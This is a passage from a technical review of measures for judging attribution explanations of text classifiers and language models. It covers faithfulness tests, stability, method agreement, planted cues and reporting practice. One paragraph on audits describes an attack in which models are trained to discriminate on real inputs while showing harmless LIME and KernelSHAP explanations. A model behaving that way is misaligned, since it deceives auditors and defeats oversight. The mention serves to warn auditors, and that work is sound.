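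If one of the three sentences contains the strongest signal, it comes first in two of the six orders, second in two and last in two. An explanation that always selected this sentence would therefore select each position a third of the time. BERT's explanations selected the last sentence slightly more often than the others, especially in non-causal texts. ModernBERT's explanations selected the three positions almost equally often in non-causal texts, with a Bias-agg of 0.01 to 0.03. In causal texts, its Bias-agg ranged from 0.01 with LIME to 0.11 with Partition SHAP.

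LIME on BERT mostly picked causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", while integrated gradients on ModernBERT also picked some punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate".

The even split is the right standard only if the model uses the strongest signal regardless of its position, which the training did not require. Since all three sentences in a text had the same label, a model could use only the last one and still classify every text correctly. Explanations that always highlighted the last sentence would then be correct. The analyst could test for this by giving the model texts that mix one causal sentence with two non-causal ones, and checking whether the position of the causal sentence changes the prediction.

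### Skewed scores from a skewed model

The same objection applies to the random sequences. Kamp, Bakker and Blok acknowledge that Bias-agg mixes the preferences of the model with those of the attribution method. Yet they conclude that the bias probably comes from the method, because nothing in their data would lead the model to prefer any word or position.

A model can favour a position even when it doesn't help predict the label. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.52 if the first token is a full stop and 0.48 if it is a comma, and ignore the other 19 tokens. On random labels, it would be right half the time, like any other model. A faithful attribution would rank the first token highest in every sequence and get a Bias-agg of 0.92.

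In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) describe a similar choice for Shapley values, which they argue should depend on the application. An explanation can be true to the model, describing what it computes, or true to the data, describing how the features relate to the outcome. The uniform distribution is a standard for explanations that are true to the data, whereas faithfulness, as this field defines it, requires explanations to be true to the model.

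There is also reason to expect such preferences in untrained or badly trained models. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (Li, 2026) found that transformers with random weights already strongly favour some next tokens, and that traces of this remain after extensive training. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) derives a preference for certain positions, often the two ends of the text, from the architecture. The theory covers causal transformers, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. BERT and ModernBERT let each token draw on tokens on both sides, so the theory does not directly explain results for these models.

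Rahimi and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from much the same observation. Their positional profiles hardly changed when they scrambled the words of a text, with correlations above 0.99, and they took this as evidence that the preference belongs to the model. But an attribution method that always favoured late positions would produce equally steady profiles. Scrambling the text therefore shows that the skew does not depend on the content, but not whether it comes from the model or the method.

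For the final layer, there is a separate reason to attribute the preference for the last position to the architecture. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* points out that a decoder computes its prediction from the final layer's values at the last position alone. Scores for that layer must therefore fall on the last position, whatever the model has learned.

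Differences between methods on the same model are better evidence that the method contributes to a preference for certain word classes or positions. Kamp, Bakker and Blok reason that if the model were the only source, every method would show the same preference. But accurate methods can also differ because they measure different things.

Vanilla gradient scored no worse than the other methods on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, despite its strong preferences. On the shuffled punctuation marks, every method had a comprehensiveness between 0.00 and 0.01 and a sufficiency between −0.07 and 0.00. (The paper's text swaps the two definitions, but its formulas match those in *ERASER*.) Kamp, Bakker and Blok conclude that these tests cannot detect bias in models that have failed to learn the task, though near-zero values may confirm that a model found nothing to exploit.

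Even that use is doubtful for vanilla gradient. The paper describes both tests as changes in the probability of the correct label, and here the labels were random. Suppose deleting the top token always raised the probability of class A by 0.2. Comprehensiveness would be −0.2 for sequences labelled A and 0.2 for those labelled B, which average to 0 even though the model depends on the token. Methods with signed scores can avoid this problem if they explain the correct label, because they then choose a different top token for each class. Averaging the absolute changes avoids it for all methods.

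Random sequences have one advantage over real text for such tests, because changing a token does not make them unnatural. In the dataset of full stops and commas, the analyst can swap one token for the other at each of the 20 positions, one at a time, and record how much the output changes, which takes 21 runs per sequence including the original. If swapping the first token changes the output most, vanilla gradient's preference for that position reflects the model. If all positions matter equally, vanilla gradient's scores are misleading about the effect of changing a token, even if they accurately describe the model's response to tiny changes in the embeddings.

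## Testing the measures on cases with a known answer

Good values on the four measures are evidence of faithfulness only if faithful scores tend to get better values than unfaithful ones. Researchers can test this in cases where they already know part of the answer, such as scores that ignore the model, models with random weights, cues planted in the training data, or models built by hand.

### Scores that ignore the model

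An attribution made without using the model can be faithful only by luck. The table compares G with three such controls. The first randomly shuffles G's magnitudes for each text, and the second gives the whole score to the first word. The third takes each word's score from an invented sentiment dictionary, where "superb" and "excellent" score 0.7, "dragged" scores −0.3 and every other word scores 0.

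| Scores | Effective number of tokens | Change when "excellent" replaces "superb" | Cosine with P | Average precision on highlights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| G | 3.8 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Shuffled scores | 3.8 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| First word only | 1.0 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Sentiment dictionary | 1.8 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The change is the L1 distance. The highlighted words are "acting" and "superb". All figures use magnitudes, averaged over random shuffles and random tie-breaks where needed.

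The dictionary does better than G on concentration and stability, and nearly as well on agreement and alignment. It would also give tokens identical scores for every training seed, but it would give them those same scores for a classifier that had only learned to count commas. An attribution can therefore do well on all four properties without containing any information about the model.

Tests of faithfulness also need a random control, because deleting almost any words lowers a model's confidence. Using BERT on short film reviews, Yin and colleagues found a comprehensiveness of 0.202 for random scores, 0.257 for gradient × input and 0.562 for LIME. The random figure is about four fifths of the figure for gradient × input.

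*XU-RS* builds this control into its measure. It zeroes the embedding of the top-ranked token, records how much the output changes, and subtracts the average change caused by zeroing 20 randomly picked tokens. The random tokens come from the same pool as the ranked ones, which excludes punctuation and formatting, so the control is not artificially easy to beat.

### Randomising the model's weights

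If scores describe what a model has learned, they should change when a researcher replaces the learned weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018, along with a similar one that uses a second model trained on shuffled labels. According to Sarpong and Commey, the best-known result was that two methods for explaining image models, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the weight check.

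Sarpong and Commey call both checks necessary but not sufficient. The sentiment dictionary would fail them because its scores never change, but shuffled scores would pass because they change every time.

For text classifiers, Zafar, Donini and colleagues found that resetting the classification layers changed the vanilla gradient's top tokens no more than retraining did. In a similar check with SHAP, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones. Sentence scores overlapped less between the two than token scores did in 10 of 12 combinations of model and dataset, and less overlap is better in this check.

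Part of that advantage may come from ranking only a few sentences and comparing medians. Two unrelated sentence rankings usually share no top sentence, whereas two unrelated sets of top tokens usually share a few tokens. With integrated gradients, sentence scores did worse than token scores on this check.

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021), in *Double Trouble*, used the check to find a flaw in input marginalisation. This method resembles leave-one-out, but it averages the classifier's output over BERT's suggested replacements for a word instead of deleting the word. They randomised the final layer of BERT classifiers and compared the scores before and after. Input marginalisation scores changed about 1.5 times less in magnitude than leave-one-out scores. On film reviews, they also changed sign less often, 62% of the time compared with 71%. The magnitudes are easier to interpret, because unrelated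 scores with evenly mixed signs would change sign only half the time.

This happens because BERT often suggests the original word. In "hot air balloons", it gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997. Suppose a classifier's probability is 0.9 with "hot" and 0.1 with any other word. The average over BERT's suggestions is then 0.8998. The method scores a word by the difference in base-2 log-odds, so "hot" gets only 0.004. If deleting the word also lowered the probability to 0.1, leave-one-out would give it 6.3. Predictable words get scores near zero however much the classifier relies on them.

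Whether an explanation method passes a randomisation test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a model for medical images and compared its built-in explanations before and after. The cosine similarity was 0.963, which looks like a failure because the explanations barely changed, but the overlap between the top 10% of regions was 0.109, close to the chance level of 0.10.

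Cosine similarity is high for any two sets of non-negative scores that are both spread out. Shuffling the magnitudes in P gives an average cosine of 0.59 with the original, compared with 0.31 for the more concentrated G. Cosine can therefore make a diffuse method look insensitive to the weights when it is not.

### Planting a cue that determines the label

Weight randomisation can show that scores depend on the model, but not that they point to the right tokens. Bastings and colleagues knew the right tokens because they had planted them in copies of real texts. For each dataset, they trained one model on the original and another on a version made 20% larger by adding these copies.

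Before testing any attribution method, they checked that the model used the cue. On new texts containing the cue, models trained on the enlarged data were right at least 99.7% of the time, so they had learned the rule. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, so nothing else in those texts predicted the label.

They planted three kinds of cue. In the simplest, one token reveals the label. In the "token in context" version, that token does so only if another special token is also present. In the "ordered pair" version, the label depends on which of two tokens comes first. Precision is the share of planted tokens that a method ranks in the top one or two places, matching the number planted. The table gives the results on film-review sentences of about 20 tokens, where random scores would give a precision of roughly 0.05 with one planted token and 0.1 with two.

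| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vanilla gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

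The vanilla gradient was nearly perfect on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of the tokens in a two-token cue. For the LSTM on toxic comments with the token-in-context cue, an analyst would have had to read an average of 26 places down the gradient's ranking to find both tokens.

A method that identified a one-token cue could still fail when the cue involved two tokens. On full-length film reviews, the precision of gradient × input on the LSTM fell from 1.00 to 0.35 when the cue depended on context. Each setting used only one trained model, so some of the smaller differences may be due to the training seed.

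Planting a cue also ensures that the correct explanation is a concentrated one. A method that finds one decisive token well may still be bad at describing a prediction that depends on thirty weak ones.

*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) applied the idea to a large language model, using actors' names as cues in film reviews. It traced how the model used the names and found attention heads that responded to them and changed the prediction. It then built an attribution method from such heads, and this method separated the planted names from other words better than existing methods did. Because the method was based on the same experiment, a different kind of cue would be a harder test.

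### Adding a passage that should not matter

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA, their method for generative models, with a distractor. Each of their 2,000 prompts contains an extract from a story, then a passage that answers a science question, then the question itself. They explained the first token of the model's answer and calculated

$$\text{DSA} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{science}} a_i - \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{story}} a_j$$

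for the tokens that the method ranked as important. On Llama-3.1-70B, HETA scored 5.10, the next-best method 3.78 and integrated gradients −0.28.

These figures do not fit the paper's description of the measure. The measure normalises the scores to sum to 1 over the paragraph, and HETA's scores are never negative, so HETA's result could not exceed 1.

The design also has two weaknesses. The science passage always comes after the story, so a method that favoured later tokens would do well. The researchers also didn't check that the model used the passage. One question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place, and a model with 70 billion parameters can probably answer "leaves" without the passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the relevant words and largely agreed with each other (F1 of 0.91), but their labels only show where the answer is in the text.

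Both gaps are easy to close. The story could come second in half the prompts, and the passage could contain a false answer. If the model repeats that answer, it must have used the passage.

### Models built by hand

A researcher who sets a model's weights by hand knows exactly how it works. *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* (2020) constructed four LSTMs that classify strings of symbols perfectly by simple strategies, such as keeping a count. All five attribution methods it tested produced heatmaps that differed from the expected ones.

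However, even when the full calculation is known, there can be more than one correct way to divide the credit among the words. In the invented review with both "superb" and "brilliant", the whole formula was known, yet the gradient, leave-one-out and the Shapley value each correctly ranked a different word first. A heatmap may therefore differ from the expected one because the method measures something different. It is safer to compute how each change to the input affects the output and check whether the scores predict the effects they are meant to describe.

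*Tracr* (2023) translates short programs into transformer weights, so the researcher knows what every layer computes, as with the hand-built LSTMs. *TracrBench* (2024) used language models to write more of these programs.

*TracrBench* argues that compiled models have simpler weights than training is likely to produce, so a method that succeeds on them may still fail on trained models. It also argues that a method that works on trained models should work on compiled ones. *Tracr* qualifies this second claim, because some methods might rely on features that only trained models have. Failure on a compiled model is therefore a reason to suspect a method, but it does not prove that the method fails on trained models.

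### Why removal tests are an imperfect standard

Most papers have no planted cue or hand-built model to check against, so they estimate faithfulness with removal tests such as comprehensiveness. These tests run the model on texts unlike its training data.

This matters more when more words are missing. In experiments by Pham and colleagues, deleting one word lowered a classifier's accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, while deleting about half the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Part of that drop comes from lost information and part from the broken text, and we can't tell from accuracy alone how much comes from each.

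Deleting a word is especially disruptive for parsers because it changes the structure they are supposed to find. Yin and colleagues compared a parser's output before and after each test and found a similarity of about 0.8 after deletion and at least 0.95 after small changes to the embeddings.

The way a test removes words can also determine which method scores best. Pham and colleagues compared input marginalisation with leave-one-out by removing the top-ranked words one at a time and measuring the area under the model's confidence curve, where a lower area is better.

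| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalisation | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | Deletes them | 0.473 | **0.424** |
| Film reviews | Replaces them using BERT | **0.492** | 0.507 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Deletes them | 0.391 | **0.251** |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | Replaces them using BERT | **0.282** | 0.333 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* found the same pattern with three methods and lists such comparisons among the faulty inferences it describes.

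Retraining is one way around the problem of unnatural inputs. The researcher deletes the top-ranked words from every training and test text, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the deleted words were important, accuracy should fall. Pham and colleagues deleted 10% of the words in film reviews and trained five models per method. Accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% for leave-one-out, 76.2% for input marginalisation and 89.2% for random words. The difference between leave-one-out and input marginalisation was significant at 10% deletion, but not at 20% or 30%.

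This shows that both methods found informative words, but the retrained models differ from the model that the scores describe. Suppose the original model relied only on "superb" in reviews that also contain "brilliant". A correct explanation would cause "superb" to be deleted, and the retrained model would learn to use "brilliant" instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct explanation would look bad.

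### Scores that keep more words

Soft-NC and Soft-NS try to avoid broken texts by masking tokens at random instead of deleting a fixed set. For Soft-NS, each token's score is its probability of being kept. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the full text and for the masked text, and let $\Delta_0$ be the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0} \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

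Soft-NC reverses the masking, so high-scoring tokens are the most likely to disappear. Higher is better for both.

The earlier comparison with random scores showed that Soft-NS favours methods with larger scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, the paper that introduced Grad-ELLM, makes the same criticism of Soft-NC. In the worked sentence, if an analyst divides each column's magnitudes by its largest value, G keeps 1.7 words on average and P keeps 3.3. This gives P an advantage on Soft-NS whether or not it gives the right words high scores.

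The paper's correction, the power $\alpha$, sets the expected share of kept tokens to a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

To keep two of the eight words on average, $\alpha$ must be about 0.81 for G and 2.9 for P. Both explanations then keep the same amount of text, though the correction also makes P much more concentrated. The paper repeats this for targets from 5% to 95% and reports the area under the resulting curve.

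The bias is clearer for Soft-NS than for Soft-NC. On film reviews with Llama, random scores came second on the uncorrected Soft-NS, behind Grad-ELLM, which also kept many words. On Soft-NC, random scores got 0.005, the same as integrated gradients, even though the random scores were much higher on average.

After the correction, random scores had the lowest average Soft-NS on Llama-3.1-70B, at 0.51 compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the other methods. Their average Soft-NC was 0.377, slightly higher than that of DeepLIFT, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Either these three methods are hardly better than chance on this model or the corrected Soft-NC does not detect the difference. Grad-ELLM had the highest average Soft-NC, at 0.420, but the researchers chose its number of layers by trying several settings on the same measures.

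Pramanik and colleagues report much higher Soft-NC scores for HETA than for nine other methods, but they used the measure without this correction. Part of HETA's lead could therefore come from the size of its attribution scores.

### Evidence for concentration

Sun and colleagues measured entropy and comprehensiveness for the same three token-level methods. On BERT, attention was the most concentrated method and the best on comprehensiveness. With three methods, this match would occur by chance one time in three, so it is very weak evidence that the two properties go together. On BART, Shapley values did best on comprehensiveness, but entropy showed no clear trend across the types of explanation in the study.

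In other results, less concentrated methods scored higher on faithfulness. In the test by Dhaini and colleagues, integrated gradients were the most concentrated, but DeepLIFT looked the most faithful. Grad-ELLM spreads its scores more evenly than DeepLIFT or the vanilla gradient, but it had the best average Soft-NC after correction.

### Evidence for stability

The results from Yin and colleagues allow a rough check of whether more stable methods are also more faithful. Ranking their eight attribution methods for BERT gives these Spearman correlations:

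| Dataset | Stability and comprehensiveness | Stability and sensitivity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Short film reviews | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| News articles | 0.26 | 0.52 |

The sensitivity test measures the smallest change to the top tokens' embeddings that flips the prediction. A positive correlation means that more stable methods did better on this test. With only eight methods, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant. On the BiLSTM, stability correlated negatively with comprehensiveness on all three datasets.

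The stronger link with sensitivity may exist because the two most stable methods, like the sensitivity test, measure the effect of small changes to the embeddings.

Tests with planted cues don't support stability as a measure of explanation quality either. On short film reviews, the vanilla gradient was about equally stable on BERT (0.850) and the BiLSTM (0.860). But in the experiments by Bastings and colleagues, the method found every ordered pair on BERT and only half of the planted tokens on the LSTM.

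*Logic Traps* argues that unstable attribution scores may be correct, because replacing words with synonyms can change which words a model relies on even when its prediction stays the same. The researchers built a classifier in two parts, one that selects 20% of the words in a review and one that sees only those words. The selection therefore shows what the prediction depends on, without any attribution method. They then replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, looking for versions that kept the prediction but changed the selection. In 32% of reviews, they found a version that shared no selected words with the original, even counting synonyms as the same word. When they replaced a fifth of the words, this rose to 51%.

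An ordinary classifier may not switch between words so abruptly, but the experiment shows that the same prediction can rest on different evidence. The paper recommends testing stability on models trained to resist such substitutions and leaving out low-confidence predictions.

### Evidence for agreement between methods

The planted cues show that two methods can agree and both be wrong. On BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision on all nine combinations of dataset and cue. Bastings and colleagues conclude that averaging the gradient over many steps from that baseline made no difference. Both methods missed the single planted token in 71% of the film-review sentences. A majority vote among these two methods and the vanilla gradient would often have overruled the vanilla gradient when it was right.

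LIME and the vanilla gradient, which work very differently, both found that token at least 98% of the time. Their agreement would have been good evidence that they were right, as the argument about independent errors predicts. But an analyst could not have worked out from agreement alone which pair to trust.

### Evidence for linguistic alignment

Sun and colleagues compared single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of phrases across 12 combinations of model, dataset and underlying method. Single tokens had the highest comprehensiveness in seven of the 12 and always beat random selection. But they often matched human highlights less well than random selection did.

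Pairs of phrases matched the highlights better and had the best sufficiency in seven cases. They also helped a second model the most in learning to predict the first model's outputs, with the best result in nine cases and a gain of up to 7.9 F1 points. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the context that whole phrases provide. The extra words make an explanation easier to use even if the prediction does not depend on them, which would also explain the lower comprehensiveness.

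Pham and colleagues saw a similar conflict when they changed LIME to replace words using BERT instead of masking them. The new version did slightly better in every retraining test but matched human highlights slightly less well, with an F1 of 0.557 compared with 0.568.

*Logic Traps* argues that a mismatch with human highlights is not evidence against an attribution, because models and people may solve a task differently. It trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then replaced every question with an empty string. The model gave the same answer 64% of the time, usually with little loss of confidence. A faithful attribution for those answers might give the question almost no credit, but few annotators would leave it out.

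## Choosing, combining and reporting the measures

None of the four properties has proved a reliable substitute for faithfulness, so no single measure suits every use of an explanation. The intended use determines which measures are worth computing and which test must come first.

### Matching measures to purposes

| Purpose | First test | Most useful measures afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging a model | Edit the highlighted words and see whether the output changes | Stability over repeated runs |
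| Comparing attribution methods | Plant a cue that the model demonstrably uses, with random scores as a control | Several tests of faithfulness, then stability |
| Showing explanations to users | Test faithfulness on the kind of text that users will see | Concentration, stability, and how well users predict the model's behaviour |
| Supporting an audit | Make natural edits to the relevant words and run the deployed model | Stability over repeated runs, agreement between unrelated methods |

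Linguistic alignment is a poor guide for debugging because odd highlights may show a real fault in the model, and a model can still be faulty when the highlights look sensible. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which KernelSHAP highlights plausible words for an emotion classifier that still makes mistakes. The mistakes occur because the data sources numbered the emotions differently, which word highlights could not reveal.

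One faithfulness test is not enough to compare attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and the method that scored best on one measure often scored worst on another.

For users, concentration and alignment matter more, but only once the scores pass a faithfulness test. Without that test, the analyst is selecting for persuasiveness rather than accuracy. User satisfaction cannot replace it. In the study by Dhaini and colleagues, participants with less experience of language technology rated the toolkit higher on most criteria than experienced participants did.

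An auditor also has to consider that the developer may want to hide something. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack by Slack and colleagues, who trained models that discriminated on real data but whose LIME and KernelSHAP explanations looked harmless. Both methods query the model with altered inputs that don't resemble real ones, and a model can learn to behave differently on those. An ordinary sentence with "he" swapped for "she" is harder for a model to distinguish from real input. Variation between training seeds matters mainly if the auditor wants to draw conclusions about the task and not just the deployed model.

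### Averaging the measures into one score

A single combined score is convenient, but a good result on one measure can then offset a failure on another. The next table compares G with a method that always gives the whole score to the first word. Suppose that deleting "superb" lowers the probability of *positive* by 0.20 and deleting "The" does not change it.

| Measure (higher is better) | G | First word only |
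|---|---:|---:|
| Concentration (1 − normalised entropy) | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Stability (1 − half the L1 distance) | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Average precision on human highlights | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Comprehensiveness at k = 1 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| *Average* | 0.56 | 0.58 |

The useless method has the higher average, even though the average includes a test of faithfulness. Equal weights do not give the measures equal influence, because the two methods differ by 0.64 on concentration and by only 0.20 on comprehensiveness. It is safer to exclude any method that does no better on faithfulness than random scores, then compare the rest on each property separately.

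Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models*, average four measures with equal weights. Human-reasoning agreement compares the ranking of words with one made by three machine learning experts for 100 texts per dataset. Robustness is the average change per word after an edit, subtracted from 1 so that higher is better. Consistency compares explanations with attention weights, and contrastivity measures how much the explanations for two classes differ. These are the results for film reviews with TinyBERT, a small version of BERT:

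| Method | Human agreement | 1 − change | Consistency | Contrastivity | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.98 | −0.96 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Attention | 0.17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.58 |

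Attention gets 0.50 of its 0.58 score from robustness and consistency. Consistency compares two models trained with different seeds. For each text, it measures the distance between the models' attention weights and the distance between their explanations, then correlates the two distances over all texts. When the explanations are the attention weights, the two distances are the same, so attention's near-perfect score (0.9999 for all five models on both datasets) follows from how consistency is defined.

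For the other methods, the measure assumes that attention shows how a model reasons. *A Unified Framework with Novel Metrics* (Mersha, Yigezu and colleagues, 2025) makes this assumption explicit by describing consistency as alignment with the model's internal attention patterns. But researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention explains predictions.

Grad-CAM, a gradient method designed for images, has a published combined score of 0.66, but the paper's formula gives 0.18. Dropping the minus sign from −0.96 gives the published figure.

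Contrastivity depends heavily on how the analyst prepares the scores. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of shares:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

With two classes, the probability of *negative* is one minus the probability of *positive*, so the gradients for the two classes differ only in sign. The divergence between the two explanations is therefore 0 if the analyst uses magnitudes. If the analyst clips negative scores to zero instead, no word has a nonzero score in both explanations, and the divergence is infinite.

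LIME had the highest combined score in most of Mersha and colleagues' comparisons, and they conclude that it is a reliable choice. However, none of the four measures tests whether the highlighted words affected the prediction. A sentiment dictionary that made no use of the model could also score well on human agreement and robustness.

Dhaini and colleagues' toolkit, *EvalxNLP*, reports faithfulness, plausibility and complexity separately instead of averaging them. They leave robustness to future work. No method did best on every measure, so they advise users to choose a method by the property that matters most for their purpose. This advice follows from their results only if faithfulness is a minimum requirement, rather than one of three properties to choose from.

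### Optimising explanations for the measures

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* goes further and trains a network to produce explanations that do well on the measures. It scores six attribution methods on relative input stability (RIS), relative output stability (ROS) and the Gini index, and forms a weighted average of their explanations. The network then learns to minimise

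$$L = \frac{0.1}{\text{RIS}} + \frac{0.3}{\text{ROS}} + 0.1\,\text{Gini} + 0.5\,D$$

where $D$ is the distance from the weighted average. The paper wants a high Gini index and low values of RIS and ROS, which measure instability. But the first three terms of this formula reward the opposite. The code may differ from the printed version, so anyone reproducing the work should check it first.

For Alzheimer's patients, the most stable version had an ROS of 12.93, compared with 16.93 for gradient × activation. Its Gini index was also lower, at 0.27 compared with 0.33. The paper concludes that its explanations are more stable than those of established methods, which is true on these measures. This does not show that they are more trustworthy, because the training objective includes the same measures used in the evaluation.

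In one version with a Gini index of 0.42, the index had a standard deviation of only 0.0003 across Alzheimer's patients, compared with 0.038 for gradient × activation. This could mean that the explanations are nearly identical for every patient, although different explanations can also have the same Gini index. One way to check is to give each patient another patient's explanation and repeat a deletion test. If the result is just as good, the explanations contain little information about the individual.

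The paper also used ChatGPT-5.1 to judge whether the highlighted text was clinically meaningful. This tests plausibility, and a network could pass it by always highlighting the same well-known cognitive tests.

### Citing agreement as support for a model

*CALM* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between SHAP and LIME to support claims about a model designed to account for cultural differences. On 1,000 texts from a dataset of social stereotypes, the two methods' explanations had an average cosine similarity of 0.672, a Pearson correlation of 0.639 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.224. All three differed significantly from "no similarity", and the paper calls the explanations coherent and "method-agnostic".

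When P's magnitudes are shuffled, their cosine with G averages 0.43 and their divergence from G averages 0.34. The significance tests assume values of 0 and 1 for unrelated explanations, which is wrong for magnitudes. The Pearson correlation is better evidence because its chance level is 0.

Even so, comparing two methods that both mask tokens cannot establish that the explanations are independent of the method. The standard deviation of the cosine similarity was 0.251, so agreement was probably weak for many texts. Shen and colleagues also plot the 50 words with the highest average scores across the two methods and note that both score words such as "terrorist" and "criminals" highly, but selecting words by their average makes this likely. The results support the narrower conclusion that SHAP and LIME agree moderately on this model and dataset.

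### Interpreting combinations of results

Most combinations of good and bad results have several possible causes. The table lists the most likely ones and a check that can help distinguish them.

| Pattern | Possible readings | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated but unstable | The model switches between decisive words, or the method is noisy | Rerun the method on the same text, then compare deletion effects before and after the edit |
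| Stable but insensitive to the model's weights | The scores follow the text or the architecture, or the similarity measure has a high chance level | Compare with shuffled scores and use top-k overlap as well as cosine |
| Only related methods agree | They share a formula or an error | Add an unrelated method and test all of them on a planted cue |
| Matches human highlights, but deletion has little effect | The method finds what people expect, or other words carry the same information | Delete the highlighted words together with their likely substitutes |
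| Deletion has a large effect, but the scores do not match highlights | The model uses a shortcut, the highlights are incomplete, or deletion broke the text | Replace the words with natural alternatives |
| Stable for one model but different across training seeds | The models use different words, or the method is sensitive to small differences in weights | Compare deletion effects across the models |
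| Diffuse scores on a generated response | Many prompt tokens matter, or averaging over steps hid the peaks | Measure concentration separately for each output token |

Feature ablation, which replaces one internal value at a time, shows the first pattern in the clinical study. It had the highest Gini index of the study's six established methods, so it would have been the best choice by that measure alone, but its stability was poor.

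### What a study must report

Readers cannot interpret a score without knowing how researchers produced it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for attribution studies because, in their view, every method makes assumptions that researchers should state. They argue that dependence on a baseline is a fault only if researchers hide the baseline or present their result as the only correct one. *Saliency Cards* (2022) proposes a standard summary for attribution methods. Its ten attributes cover how a method works, how it responds to changes in the model or data, and how people perceive its results.

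A study of the four properties also needs to give the settings of its measures. The entries on the right are invented examples.

| Item | Example of an adequate statement |
|---|---|
| Target output | Logit of the predicted class |
| Attribution settings | Integrated gradients, 100 steps, mask-token baseline |
| Preparation | Sum over coordinates and word pieces, no special tokens |
| Sign and normalisation | Magnitudes, divided by their sum |
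| Value of k | 3, with results for 1 to 10 in an appendix |
| Input lengths | Median of 21 words, middle half from 14 to 28 |
| Neighbourhood | 50 versions per text, up to 10% synonyms, same class, logit within 0.2 |
| Chance level | Average of 100 shuffles for each text |
| Number of seeds | Five training seeds, ten attribution runs per model |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval from resampling texts |

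Some of these items are useful only when reported together. For example, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency for the top 10% to 50% of tokens. The top 10% is two tokens in a 20-token sentence but 80 in an 800-token review, so the reader also needs the text lengths.

A paper can report its settings briefly. *VARSHAP* (2025), which studies tabular data, lists them in one short appendix, including ten samples for maximum sensitivity and a tolerance of 0.05 for effective complexity. Because the paper states the number of samples, readers can see that ten is few for a worst-case measure.

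Confidence intervals should treat the text as the unit, not the token. Scores within a text depend on one another, so 200 texts of 50 tokens do not provide 10,000 independent observations. If results for tokens in the same text have a correlation of 0.1, the correct interval is about 2.4 times as wide as the one calculated from tokens:

$$\sqrt{1 + (50-1)\times 0.1} = 2.43$$

The simplest solution is to resample whole texts with replacement, recalculate the measure each time and report the range of the middle 95% of results. To compare two methods, the analyst should use the same resampled texts for both and report this range for the difference between their results.

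Testing on more texts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from training. The figures from Shen and colleagues give a narrow 95% interval for the average cosine, 0.656 to 0.688, but this interval describes one model, and retraining could move the average outside it. A study that makes claims about a type of model should therefore resample the trained models as well as the texts.

### What the toolkits compute

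Software libraries can calculate many of these measures, but the libraries cover different properties. The table follows the 2025 descriptions by Dhaini and colleagues and by Poché and colleagues.

| Toolkit | Built for | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| Quantus | Several kinds of data | General measures, including relative stability and the Gini index, but none specific to text |
| ferret | Text classification | Five attribution methods and six measures, covering faithfulness and human highlights |
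| Inseq | Text generation | Attribution scores, with no built-in measures of their quality |
| Captum | Several kinds of data and tasks | 22 attribution methods, infidelity and maximum sensitivity |
| EvalxNLP | Text classification | Eight attribution methods, four measures of faithfulness, three of match with human highlights, entropy and the Gini index |
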